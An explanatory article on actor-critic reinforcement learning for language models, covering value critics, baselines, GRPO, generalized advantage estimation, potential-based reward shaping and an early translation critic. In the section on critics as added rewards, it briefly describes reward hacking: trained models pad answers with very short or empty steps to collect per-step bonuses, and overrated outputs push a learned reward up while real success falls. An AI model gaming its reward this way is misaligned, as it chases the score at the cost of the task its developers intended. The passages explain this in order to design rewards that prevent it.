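# Actor-critic training of language models: how a learned critic assigns credit to generated text

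## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Actor-critic training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn higher numerical rewards. It trains two models together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the current situation. In language model training, the language model is the actor, and the critic is a second model that takes an unfinished text and estimates the reward the finished text will earn.

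Developers usually turn to reinforcement learning late in training a language model. They first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and then to reproduce example answers. Both stages supply a correct token at every position, but many tasks offer less detailed feedback. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the usual feedback as a correctness score for a final answer, a human preference judgment on a complete response, or a pass or fail from a set of code tests. Such feedback arrives only once the text is complete, and it does not indicate which of the tokens, often thousands, were responsible for the result. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment, and a critic is one way to approach it.

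### Prefixes, tokens and rewards

To apply reinforcement learning to text generation, researchers describe it as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and the action as the next token. Adding that token to the end of the prefix gives the new state. The process stops when the actor produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. The actor chooses each token from a vocabulary that typically contains 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

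A language model can serve as the actor without modification because it already computes a probability π(a | s) for each possible next token a, given any prefix s. These probabilities form a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

All the randomness comes from the actor. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, whereas a robot that repeats a movement may get a different result. Researchers can therefore restore any prefix exactly and have the actor finish it again as many times as their computing budget allows. Calls to a search engine or another outside tool bring back some uncertainty.

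In principle, every token could receive its own reward. Usually, as in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a verifier gives the finished answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and every earlier token receives 0. This is mostly because finished answers are easier for people and programs to check. A test suite needs a program that runs, and an answer key can only be compared with a final answer. Intermediate steps can also be scored, but this requires human labels or extra computation.

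The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the text. Only the last token receives a reward, and researchers commonly give later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, so the return is the same at every point. Many systems also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model, which makes the return vary a little along the text.

For tasks without an answer key, the final score often comes from a reward model. Annotators, or sometimes other AI systems, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a model to give the preferred response the higher score, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

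P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Here x is the prompt, and r(x, y) is the score for response y. A one-point lead over the other response corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers y, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. The reward model scores finished texts, and the score does not depend on which actor wrote them. A critic scores unfinished texts as well, and its scores depend on the actor that will complete them.

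### A problem in two steps

Suppose the actor solves a problem in two steps, each of which stands for many tokens. The first step is sound or flawed with probability 0.5 each. After a sound step the actor reaches a correct answer with probability 0.8, and after a flawed one with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Four things can happen:

| First step | Answer | Probability | Reward |
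|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.1 | 0 |
| Flawed | Correct | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 0.4 | 0 |

The critic learns to predict the state value, V. For a text with one final reward, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines V as the expected final reward when the current actor continues from a given prefix. After a sound first step, V is 0.8 because the actor goes on to earn a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise. After a flawed first step, V is 0.2. Before the first step, when the actor is equally likely to take either one, V is the average of the two values: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

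These values depend on both the actor and the text. If the actor learned to recover from a flawed first step half the time, the value of that step would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the value at the start would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. The reward for any particular finished answer would not change.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, J. For a prompt x, this is the sum, over every possible text y, of the text's probability times its reward:

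J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

The actor's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) affect the probabilities π but not the reward R. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) R(x, y)

Nobody can add up this sum, since there are far too many possible texts. But the gradient of log π is ∇π divided by π, so ∇π equals π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over texts that the actor actually writes, and sampling can estimate an average:

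∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the last factor splits into one term for each token:

∇J = E[R(x, y) · Σₜ gₜ], where gₜ = ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each gₜ is the direction of parameter change that makes token aₜ more probable after prefix sₜ. Ronald Williams published the resulting method, REINFORCE, in 1992. The actor generates a text, the text receives a reward, and the training program moves the parameters along the sum of the gₜ, scaled by that reward. The program doesn't need the reward's derivative, so a pass or fail is enough. The scaled sum is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, meaning that it averages out to that gradient over enough sampled texts.

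The REINFORCE gradient estimate is very noisy, however. In the two-step problem, REINFORCE raises the probability of every token in each correct answer and makes no update for wrong ones. One correct answer in five contains a flawed first step, which the update strengthens as much as it would a sound one. A single sample can easily favor a flawed step, but the average update still favors sound steps because they lead to a reward four times as often.

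Longer answers make this noise worse. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace the noise to two causes. The sum of the gₜ behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with the number of tokens, and the single final reward multiplies every term in the sum. If one token in a 4,000-token answer decides whether the result is right, the other 3,999 terms cancel out over many samples, but not within any one of them. If all the terms are of similar size, the irrelevant tokens contribute about a hundred times as much variance as they would in a 40-token answer, while the useful signal is no larger.

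### Baselines

The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the reward:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) · Σₜ gₜ]

Subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged. At any prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradients of those probabilities add up to 0. Therefore gₜ averages to zero at every prefix, and so does b times gₜ, as long as b does not depend on the token the actor chose. It can still depend on the prompt and on other answers to the same prompt, and it can change from one prefix to the next.

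The baseline does change the variance. For the second step of the example, the average squared weight on a token's term is 0.5 with no baseline. A constant baseline of 0.5 makes every weight either +0.5 or −0.5, which lowers the average square to 0.25. Using the value of the prefix the actor has reached, 0.8 or 0.2, lowers it to 0.16. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) show in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that any function of the state can serve as the baseline, and they likewise recommend using the best available approximation of V in practice.

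The proof assumes that the actor being trained generated the texts, which is only roughly true in large systems. One program generates text quickly while another computes gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical. Engineers correct for the mismatch by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they often cap that ratio so that a few samples don't dominate. Han and Hu show that capping breaks the cancellation, so adding a constant to every reward changes the gradient. When the ratios apply token by token, subtracting a group's average reward generally introduces some bias unless the training program also centres the gradient terms.

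One source of baselines is the average reward of a group of answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the actor write several answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A stands for advantage, which in general means how much better a choice is than what the actor would do on average at that point. In GRPO every token of an answer receives the same Aᵢ. Suppose the actor writes ten answers to the two-step problem, in the exact proportions of the table. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the five correct answers receive +1 and the five wrong ones −1. The flawed step that preceded a correct answer therefore receives +1, and the sound step that preceded a wrong answer receives −1. Averaged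 over the ten answers, sound steps receive +0.6 and flawed steps −0.6. These averages have the right sign, but the advantages of individual steps may not, because GRPO doesn't score the steps within a text separately.

Han and Hu show that including answer i's own reward in the group mean is harmless when the weights are not divided by the standard deviation, even though it seems to break the rule on independence. For a group of G answers, the resulting gradient is (G − 1)/G times the gradient obtained by leaving each answer's own reward out of the mean, and the learning rate can absorb this constant factor.

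A more serious limitation appears when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. Every Aᵢ is then zero, and as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the actor learns nothing from the group except through any penalty for drifting from the original model. If the actor solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of sixteen will contain no correct answer. *Rewarding the Unlikely* kept a buffer of answers with non-zero advantages and updated the actor only when the buffer was full. Groups also require computation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

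Group averages do not always reduce the noise enough either. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, runs with existing baselines improved for hundreds of steps, then collapsed as the size of the gradient surged. Their own baseline is also computed from a group, but it varies with position in the text and gives more weight to answers whose tokens have so far produced large gradients. It kept training stable, and with groups of four it matched the performance of groups of 32. These results are decent evidence that variance caused the collapse, which the surge alone would not have established. But at each position the baseline is still the same for every answer in the group, so it would not distinguish a sound first step from a flawed one.

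The other main source is a learned critic, which can assign different values to those two prefixes. The idea goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), whose program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. One component chose the forces, and an "adaptive critic" turned the delayed failure signal into an evaluation at every moment. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that a learned value function of a suitable form can replace the true one without distorting the policy gradient. *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which Konda and Tsitsiklis presented at the same conference, combined an actor with a critic because actor-only methods have high variance and critic-only methods offer few guarantees about the resulting policy.

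Researchers define "actor-critic" differently. The lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, which reserves the term for methods that bootstrap, meaning they use the critic's later estimates in place of the observed outcome. That definition excludes REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Yang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for methods that learn a value function to reduce the variance of the actor's updates, and most work on language models uses it this way too.

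A critic also keeps learning from all past episodes, whereas an actor-only method estimates each new gradient independently of the earlier ones, as Konda and Tsitsiklis observed. A group average likewise applies only to one prompt in one batch. A critic can also use the group's results, as in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, where the critic's input includes other answers to the same prompt and their rewards.

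Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1999 that learning a value function appeared to be essential for rapid learning, and that REINFORCE, which works without one, had attracted relatively little attention. For language models, however, Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that policy-gradient methods without a critic dominate current practice. Part of the reason is the extra computation, since the critic is typically about the same size as the actor. The critic's task is also difficult, because it has to estimate a value at each of thousands of prefixes and usually has only one reward per text to learn from.

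## How a critic divides one reward among many tokens

A critic estimates the expected return from each prefix, but the policy gradient needs a weight for each token. That weight comes from comparing the critic's estimate before the token with either its estimate or the actual outcome after it.

### State values, action values and advantages

Work on language models takes its formulas largely from a paper on simulated robots, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. If rₜ is the reward that follows token aₜ at prefix sₜ, the definitions are:

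V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … | sₜ]

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … | sₜ, aₜ]

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

The action value Q differs from the state value V only in fixing the next token. V is the average of Q over possible next tokens, weighted by the actor's probabilities, so the advantages (Q − V) at any prefix average to zero under the same weights.

In text generation, the prefix and the token together determine the next prefix, so Q can be computed from V: Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). A finished text has a value of 0 because no reward remains. When the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of every token before the last is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the change in value that the token causes. The last token's advantage is the reward R minus the value of the prefix before it.

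In the two-step problem, V is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after a sound first step and 0.2 after a flawed one. A sound first step therefore has an advantage of +0.3 and a flawed one −0.3. After a sound first step, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 and a wrong one 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. After a flawed first step, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. A wrong answer counts more heavily against the second step when the first was sound, because the expected reward was higher at that point.

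Nobody knows V exactly for a real language model, so the critic supplies an estimate, V̂. The simplest way to train it is to take every prefix of every sampled text and minimize the squared difference between V̂(sₜ) and the reward R that the full text received. Any one reward is a poor estimate of V, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean reward over continuations of that prefix, which is V. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison trained their critics this way in *Le Critique* (2026).

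### The residual and the GAE sum

The temporal-difference residual compares two successive estimates:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

When a text receives a single reward R at the end, δₜ for every token except the last is the change in the critic's estimate when that token is added. For the last token, δₜ is R − V̂(sₜ). If the critic is exact, δₜ equals the advantage of token aₜ.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from a token to the end of the text, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, at each step:

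Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The formula of Schulman and colleagues also contains a discount γ, which gives less weight to later rewards. They point out that setting γ below 1 biases the gradient no matter how accurate the critic is. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that language model training commonly sets γ to 1. In that case, γ drops out of the formula.

At λ = 0 only δₜ remains, and each token receives just the change in the critic's estimate. At λ = 1 every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If sₙ is the prefix before the last token, the sum is

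[V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)] + [V̂(sₜ₊₂) − V̂(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [R − V̂(sₙ)] = R − V̂(sₜ)

so each token receives the outcome minus the value of the prefix before it.

Suppose the actor takes a sound first step and then gives a wrong answer, and the critic is exact. The residuals are +0.3 and −0.8. At λ = 0 these are the weights for the two steps. At λ = 1 the first step receives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the second −0.8. An intermediate λ of 0.5 gives the first step 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The average of a large group, without division by the standard deviation, gives both steps 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The weights for all four possible texts, with the first step's weight before the second's, are:

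| Text | Probability | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct | 0.4 | +0.3, +0.2 | +0.5, +0.2 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Sound, wrong | 0.1 | +0.3, −0.8 | −0.5, −0.8 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Flawed, correct | 0.1 | −0.3, +0.8 | +0.5, +0.8 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Flawed, wrong | 0.4 | −0.3, −0.2 | −0.5, −0.2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A sound first step gets the same average weight at λ = 1 as at λ = 0, even though at λ = 1 its weight is negative whenever the second step goes wrong. At λ = 1, the 80% of sound steps that lead to a correct answer receive +0.5 and the other 20% receive −0.5, so the average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. The standard deviation is 0.4, which is larger than the mean, and it takes 16 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.1. At λ = 0, every sound first step receives +0.3, so one sample is enough.

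With a large group, the group average also leads to the same average update as an exact critic. After a sound first step, it gives the second step a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, while the true advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. Both weights are too high by 0.3, but a constant shift at a given prefix cancels out over many samples. So an exact critic would only reduce the number of samples needed to find the same credit.

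In a text of any length, if the critic is exact, the residuals after a token average to zero whichever token the actor chose, because advantages average to zero at every prefix. Including these later residuals in the token's weight adds noise without changing its mean. In a 4,000-token answer where a single token settles the result, an exact critic at λ = 0 would give a non-zero weight to that token only. At λ = 1, every earlier token would receive the same weight as that token, and every later token would receive zero because the outcome is already certain.

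### Why an inaccurate baseline adds no bias

At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, and the weight of token aₜ is the outcome R minus the critic's estimate at sₜ. That estimate is the same whichever token the actor chooses, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) averages to zero at every prefix, so even a badly wrong estimate cancels out of the average gradient. For a fixed prefix and token, R averages to Q(sₜ, aₜ), so the average gradient is the same as if Q(sₜ, aₜ) alone were the weight.

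The two-step problem illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the critic's estimate after a sound step is 1 instead of 0.8. At λ = 1, the second step then receives an advantage of 0 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so only wrong answers contribute to its update. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of log π for the correct and the wrong second step. Weighted by their probabilities, they average to zero, so 0.8g₊ + 0.2g₋ = 0 and therefore 0.2g₋ = −0.8g₊. The average update with the faulty critic is 0.2 × (−1) × g₋ = 0.8g₊. The exact critic gives the same average, 0.8 × 0.2 × g₊ + 0.2 × (−0.8) × g₋ = 0.16g₊ + 0.64g₊ = 0.8g₊, but the variance of the update is about 78% higher with the faulty critic.

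Venkatraman and colleagues extend the condition to critics that receive more than the prefix. The extra information is allowed if it is independent of the current token, given the prefix. The critic can therefore use a reference answer, or the other answers in a group and their rewards, but not the later tokens or the reward of the answer it is evaluating.

The training schedule can break this condition. If the program fits the critic to a batch of texts before computing that batch's advantages, the critic's estimates already reflect the rewards of those texts. Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case where the critic fits the batch so closely that every residual is zero and the actor learns nothing. They therefore computed the actor's update with the critic as it was before being fitted to that batch.

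### What bootstrapping costs

Below λ = 1, later estimates from the critic also enter the weight, and those estimates do depend on the chosen token. Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error at a prefix. For a token before the last, the residual is

δₜ = A(sₜ, aₜ) + e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

The error at sₜ is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels like any other baseline. The error at sₜ₊₁ biases the gradient if it differs between tokens.

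Suppose the critic correctly estimates 0.5 at the start but wrongly estimates 0.4 after a sound step and 0.6 after a flawed one. At λ = 0, the sound step gets a weight of −0.1 and the flawed one +0.1, so training makes flawed steps more common. A larger sample only makes this mistaken update more consistent. At λ = 1, the average weights are still +0.3 for the sound step and −0.3 for the flawed one. For λ between 0 and 1, the sound step's average weight is −0.1 + 0.4λ, which is positive only if λ exceeds 0.25.

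An error that is the same at every unfinished prefix does less damage, but it can still bias the actor. If the critic overestimates each of these prefixes by c, the excess cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the next. It doesn't cancel at the final token, where the inflated estimate is subtracted from the actual reward. At λ = 0, this makes ending the text look worse than continuing it by exactly c, so a uniformly optimistic critic would push the actor towards longer answers.

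The critic's errors have little effect in a two-step problem with λ = 0.95, where the sound step's average falls only from 0.30 to 0.28, but real texts are much longer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write GAE as a weighted average of estimates that each follow the text for a certain number of tokens and then rely on the critic. Only the estimate that runs to the end uses the actual outcome, and with n tokens remaining its weight is λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens remaining, that weight is about 0.6%. The credit given to an early token in a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on the critic, which is why some recent training recipes raise λ with the length of the answer.

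Choosing λ is therefore a trade between bias and variance. For an average over B sampled texts, Wei and colleagues split the expected squared error of the gradient into two parts:

squared bias + variance / B

More samples reduce the variance but not the bias. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

Their experiments nevertheless favored some bootstrapping. For balancing a pole on a cart, results averaged over 21 runs were best with λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged walker, they were best between 0.96 and 0.99, and they found the bias at λ = 0 prohibitively large. For the walker learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well.

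The evidence from language models is less favorable to values of λ below 1. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound training method should reach a nearly perfect score on them. They used a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard actor-critic algorithm for language models, which limits how far each update can move the actor. Training was stable at λ = 1 and became unstable at 0.99. After they made several changes to the training recipe, including confining the critic's estimates to the range of possible rewards, the model learned the training problems faster at 0.99 than at 1. However, the 0.99 model's score on problems from a separate mathematics competition peaked early and then fell. The study used a deliberately small set of problems, but the result agrees with the theory that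 the benefit of bootstrapping depends on the critic's accuracy.

Results from Wei and colleagues also fit the formula. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with three versions of PPO that bootstrapped to different degrees. GRPO overtook the version that bootstrapped most once each update used 1,024 answers or more, but it only matched the other two. A method biased by bootstrapping should lose its lead as batches grow, because larger batches reduce GRPO's noise but don't remove that bias. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values of λ for language models in general, and set it to 1 in all their experiments. Other developers use one λ for the actor's advantages and another for the critic's training targets.

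### The critic as an added reward

A baseline and a bootstrap both help estimate the gradient of the original expected reward, although bootstrapping may estimate it badly. Developers can also add the critic's estimates to the reward itself, but the actor then maximizes a different total. These uses are easy to confuse because several kinds of model score unfinished texts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes process reward models, which score whether the reasoning steps are sound, from value functions, which estimate how much reward remains.

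Adding value estimates to the reward can change the best policy even if every estimate is exact. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and each step also earns a bonus equal to the value of the prefix it produces. After a sound first step, the actor could write ten needless sentences that leave its chance of success at 0.8 and collect 8 in bonuses. To maximize its reward, it would keep adding such sentences for as long as the length limit allowed.

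In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO, adding a process reward model's score for every step to the reward for a correct answer. The trained model wrote large numbers of very short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and solved fewer problems than a model trained on correctness alone. One response had a return of 146, even though the process reward model scored some of its empty steps as low as 0.12, because many small positive scores add up to a large reward.

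The actor may also find texts that a learned scoring model overrates. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) used a learned Q as the reward, and that reward kept rising after the actual success rate had begun to fall.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that never changes the best policy. It starts from a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Moving from one state to the next earns the difference:

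F = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

With a discount, the first term becomes γΦ(sₜ₊₁). Rewarding an agent for progress in this way is called reward shaping, and using differences means that the agent loses the reward it gained if it moves back. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes a program from 1998 that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles near the starting point, which would have earned it nothing for each full circle if the reward had been based on a potential.

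For a text with one final reward and no discount, the proof takes one line. The shaped rewards along the whole text add up to

R + Φ(end) − Φ(s₀) = R − Φ(s₀)

provided that the potential of every finished text is 0. The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends on the prompt alone, so shaping lowers the total for every possible answer by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Near-optimal policies keep their rank too. The ten needless sentences now earn nothing, because each leaves the potential at 0.8.

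The condition on finished texts is the only requirement that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) places on the potential when episodes have a finite length. Without it, the total would include the critic's estimate for the finished text, and the actor could gain by writing endings that the critic overrates. Ng and colleagues also showed that their form is necessary in general, because any other bonus changes the best policy in at least one task. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the software that surrounds a language model agent, reaches a similar conclusion about bonuses for particular patterns of action and uses only the final quality of the task as the reward.

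Gao and colleagues fixed their reward in a similar way. One of their two fixes replaces each step's score with the difference between adjacent scores and drops the last step's score, so the total can no longer grow with the number of steps. Both fixes stabilized training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

If the potential is the critic's value estimate, Φ = V̂, the shaped reward for each token is rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), which is the residual δₜ. The residuals of a text therefore add up to the outcome minus the starting value. For a sound step followed by a wrong answer, the residuals are +0.3 and −0.8, which sum to −0.5, the outcome of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5.

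The value function is a natural choice of potential because it lets the reward reflect a token's later consequences as soon as the actor chooses it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the result for formal proofs, where a checker can locate the first error. The shaped reward is positive for the valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The paper treats this pattern as a model of a good signal but doesn't claim the formal guarantee, because the true value function is not available.

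Schulman and colleagues use the same identity to reinterpret GAE as a sum of shaped rewards discounted by λ. At λ = 1 nothing is discounted, so the shaped rewards from token t onwards sum to R − V̂(sₜ), and adding the critic as a potential-based reward has the same effect as using it as a baseline. Below 1, the discount cuts off shaped rewards more than roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens ahead, which is 20 tokens at λ = 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. This removes noise if V̂ is close to V, but otherwise introduces bootstrapping bias.

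The invariance theorem applies only to the complete sum of shaped rewards, so it does not protect against a bad critic at low λ. With the critic that reverses the values of sound and flawed steps, the shaped rewards of every text still add up to R − 0.5, and the best policy still favors sound steps. But an actor trained at λ = 0 would learn to favor flawed steps, because each token's weight contains only the first term of the sum.

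A critic also changes during training, whereas the original theorem assumes a fixed potential. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a value model to predict how much text remains, recommends keeping the potential fixed because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes with the actor. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to changing potentials. For generated text, the disagreement matters little in practice at λ = 1. If the program scores each answer with one frozen copy of the critic, the estimates cancel within that answer, and updating the critic before the next batch does not undo this.

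## Critics that score every possible next token

A state-value critic produces one number for each prefix. An action-value critic produces an estimate of Q for every token that could come next, so training can also draw on tokens the actor did not choose. The policy gradient has an equivalent form that sums over the whole vocabulary:

∇J = E[Σₜ Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) Q(sₜ, a)]

In the two-step problem, Q is 0.8 for a sound first step and 0.2 for a flawed one. The probabilities of the two steps add up to 1, so their gradients are opposites, and the inner sum for the first step is 0.8∇π(sound) − 0.2∇π(sound) = 0.6∇π(sound). The first step gets this same update in every sampled text, regardless of which step the actor took or how the answer turned out. This removes a great deal of noise when the critic is exact, but when it is inexact, no later outcome enters the update to correct its error. A state-value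 critic at λ = 0 has the same weakness.

### A translation critic that reads the reference

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, built such a critic for machine translation. Their actor was a recurrent neural network, a design common before transformers. The reward was a version of BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. In supervised training, a model predicts each word of the reference from the reference words before it, so it isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning it is, because the actor writes the whole translation itself.

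The critic was a second recurrent network. It took the reference as input, then processed the actor's translation word by word and estimated Q for every possible next word. Giving it the reference does no harm because the critic isn't needed after training. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* makes the same argument for giving a modern critic extra information.

Because observed returns are noisy training targets, Bahdanau and colleagues trained Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards a temporal-difference target instead:

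qₜ = rₜ + Σₐ π′(a | sₜ₊₁) Q′(sₜ₊₁, a)

Here π′ and Q′ are slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic. The sum is the estimated value of the new prefix. Without a separate copy, the critic would train towards its own latest estimates, which change with every update, and such training can diverge. After each update, the program therefore moved the parameters φ′ of the copy, called the target critic, a small fraction ε of the way towards the critic's current parameters φ:

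φ′ ← εφ + (1 − ε)φ′

In the main translation experiments, ε was 0.0001, so the target critic reflected roughly the last 10,000 updates. The delayed actor, a copy of the actor that changed at the same rate, generated the translations used for training. This weakened the feedback loop between the actor and the critic, which learn from each other's output.

Rare words caused another difficulty. The actor almost never tries most of the vocabulary, so the critic has little evidence about those words and can badly overestimate them. Since the actor's update includes every word, these errors can push it towards words that make no sense. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty on the spread of the estimates at each position:

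Cₜ = Σₐ (Q(sₜ, a) − average of Q(sₜ, ·) over the vocabulary)²

The penalty pulls all the estimates towards their average. The training target counteracts this for words that the actor tries, so the penalty mainly changes the estimates for words that the actor doesn't try.

They also gave the critic a reward at every word, equal to the change in the prefix's BLEU score, which is a form of potential-based shaping. They pretrained both networks, because a random actor earns almost no reward and a random critic gives the actor no useful training signal. They first trained the actor on reference translations, then held it fixed and trained the critic on its translations. In some runs they kept a small share of the supervised gradient during joint training, because the actor's probabilities tended to concentrate on single words until its gradient vanished.

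In one example, the reference was "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor wrote "one of them I want to tell you about here". Where the actor wrote "tell", the critic gave its highest value, 3.7, to "talk".

### What the translation experiments found

The German-English data contained about 153,000 sentence pairs and the English-French data more than 12 million. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each position, and beam search keeps several candidate translations until the end. The BLEU scores were:

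| Training | German-English, greedy | German-English, beam | English-French, greedy | English-French, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 19.33 | 21.46 | 29.33 | 30.71 |
| REINFORCE, simple baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 | – | – |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 | 29.83 | 30.37 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 | 30.85 | 31.13 |

The last two English-French rows also include the supervised gradient. On German-English, greedy search improved from 19.33 to 21.66 with the actor-critic, but to 22.24 when the same critic served only as a baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that noisy updates protect a model from overfitting a small dataset, though bias in the critic could also explain the result if it misled the actor. The actor-critic fit the training sentences much better than REINFORCE and scored higher on the large English-French dataset. It also made fewer errors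 than the baseline version in three of four spelling-correction tests, where training data was practically unlimited, and about as many in the fourth. These results make the overfitting explanation plausible, but the translation scores come without error ranges, and the two methods scored nearly the same on German-English with a stronger actor.

The ablations, which removed or changed one component at a time, are easier to interpret. The full method reached a validation score of 23.16 within ten passes through the German-English data. When the target critic copied the current critic after every update, the score was 8.14. Moving it a tenth of the way toward the current critic each time brought the score back to 22.80, so the exact speed hardly mattered as long as there was some delay. Removing the spread penalty lowered the score to 20.55, and training the critic on observed returns instead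 of temporal-difference targets lowered it to 16.36. Shaping and the delayed actor each contributed about half a point or less.

In *ACTUAL*, Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017) reused this critic to train text generators, rewarding text that a classifier could not distinguish from human writing. They found it essential to include the spread penalty and to pretrain both networks. The penalty was necessary even for models that write one character at a time, so a large vocabulary cannot be the only reason that unsupported estimates cause problems.

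### Why state values became the norm

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tried the same kind of critic on a harder problem. During reinforcement learning, their system had no reference translations. It produced one translation of each sentence and received one rating for it. They could not get reasonable results from an action-value critic, which they attribute partly to the missing reference and the missing word-by-word rewards. The missing reference probably mattered more, since removing the word-by-word rewards had lowered Bahdanau and colleagues' score by only 0.55 points.

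They switched to a state-value critic and used it only as a baseline. In principle, a state-value critic loses no information, since Q can be computed from V. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* to choose tokens with a state-value model.

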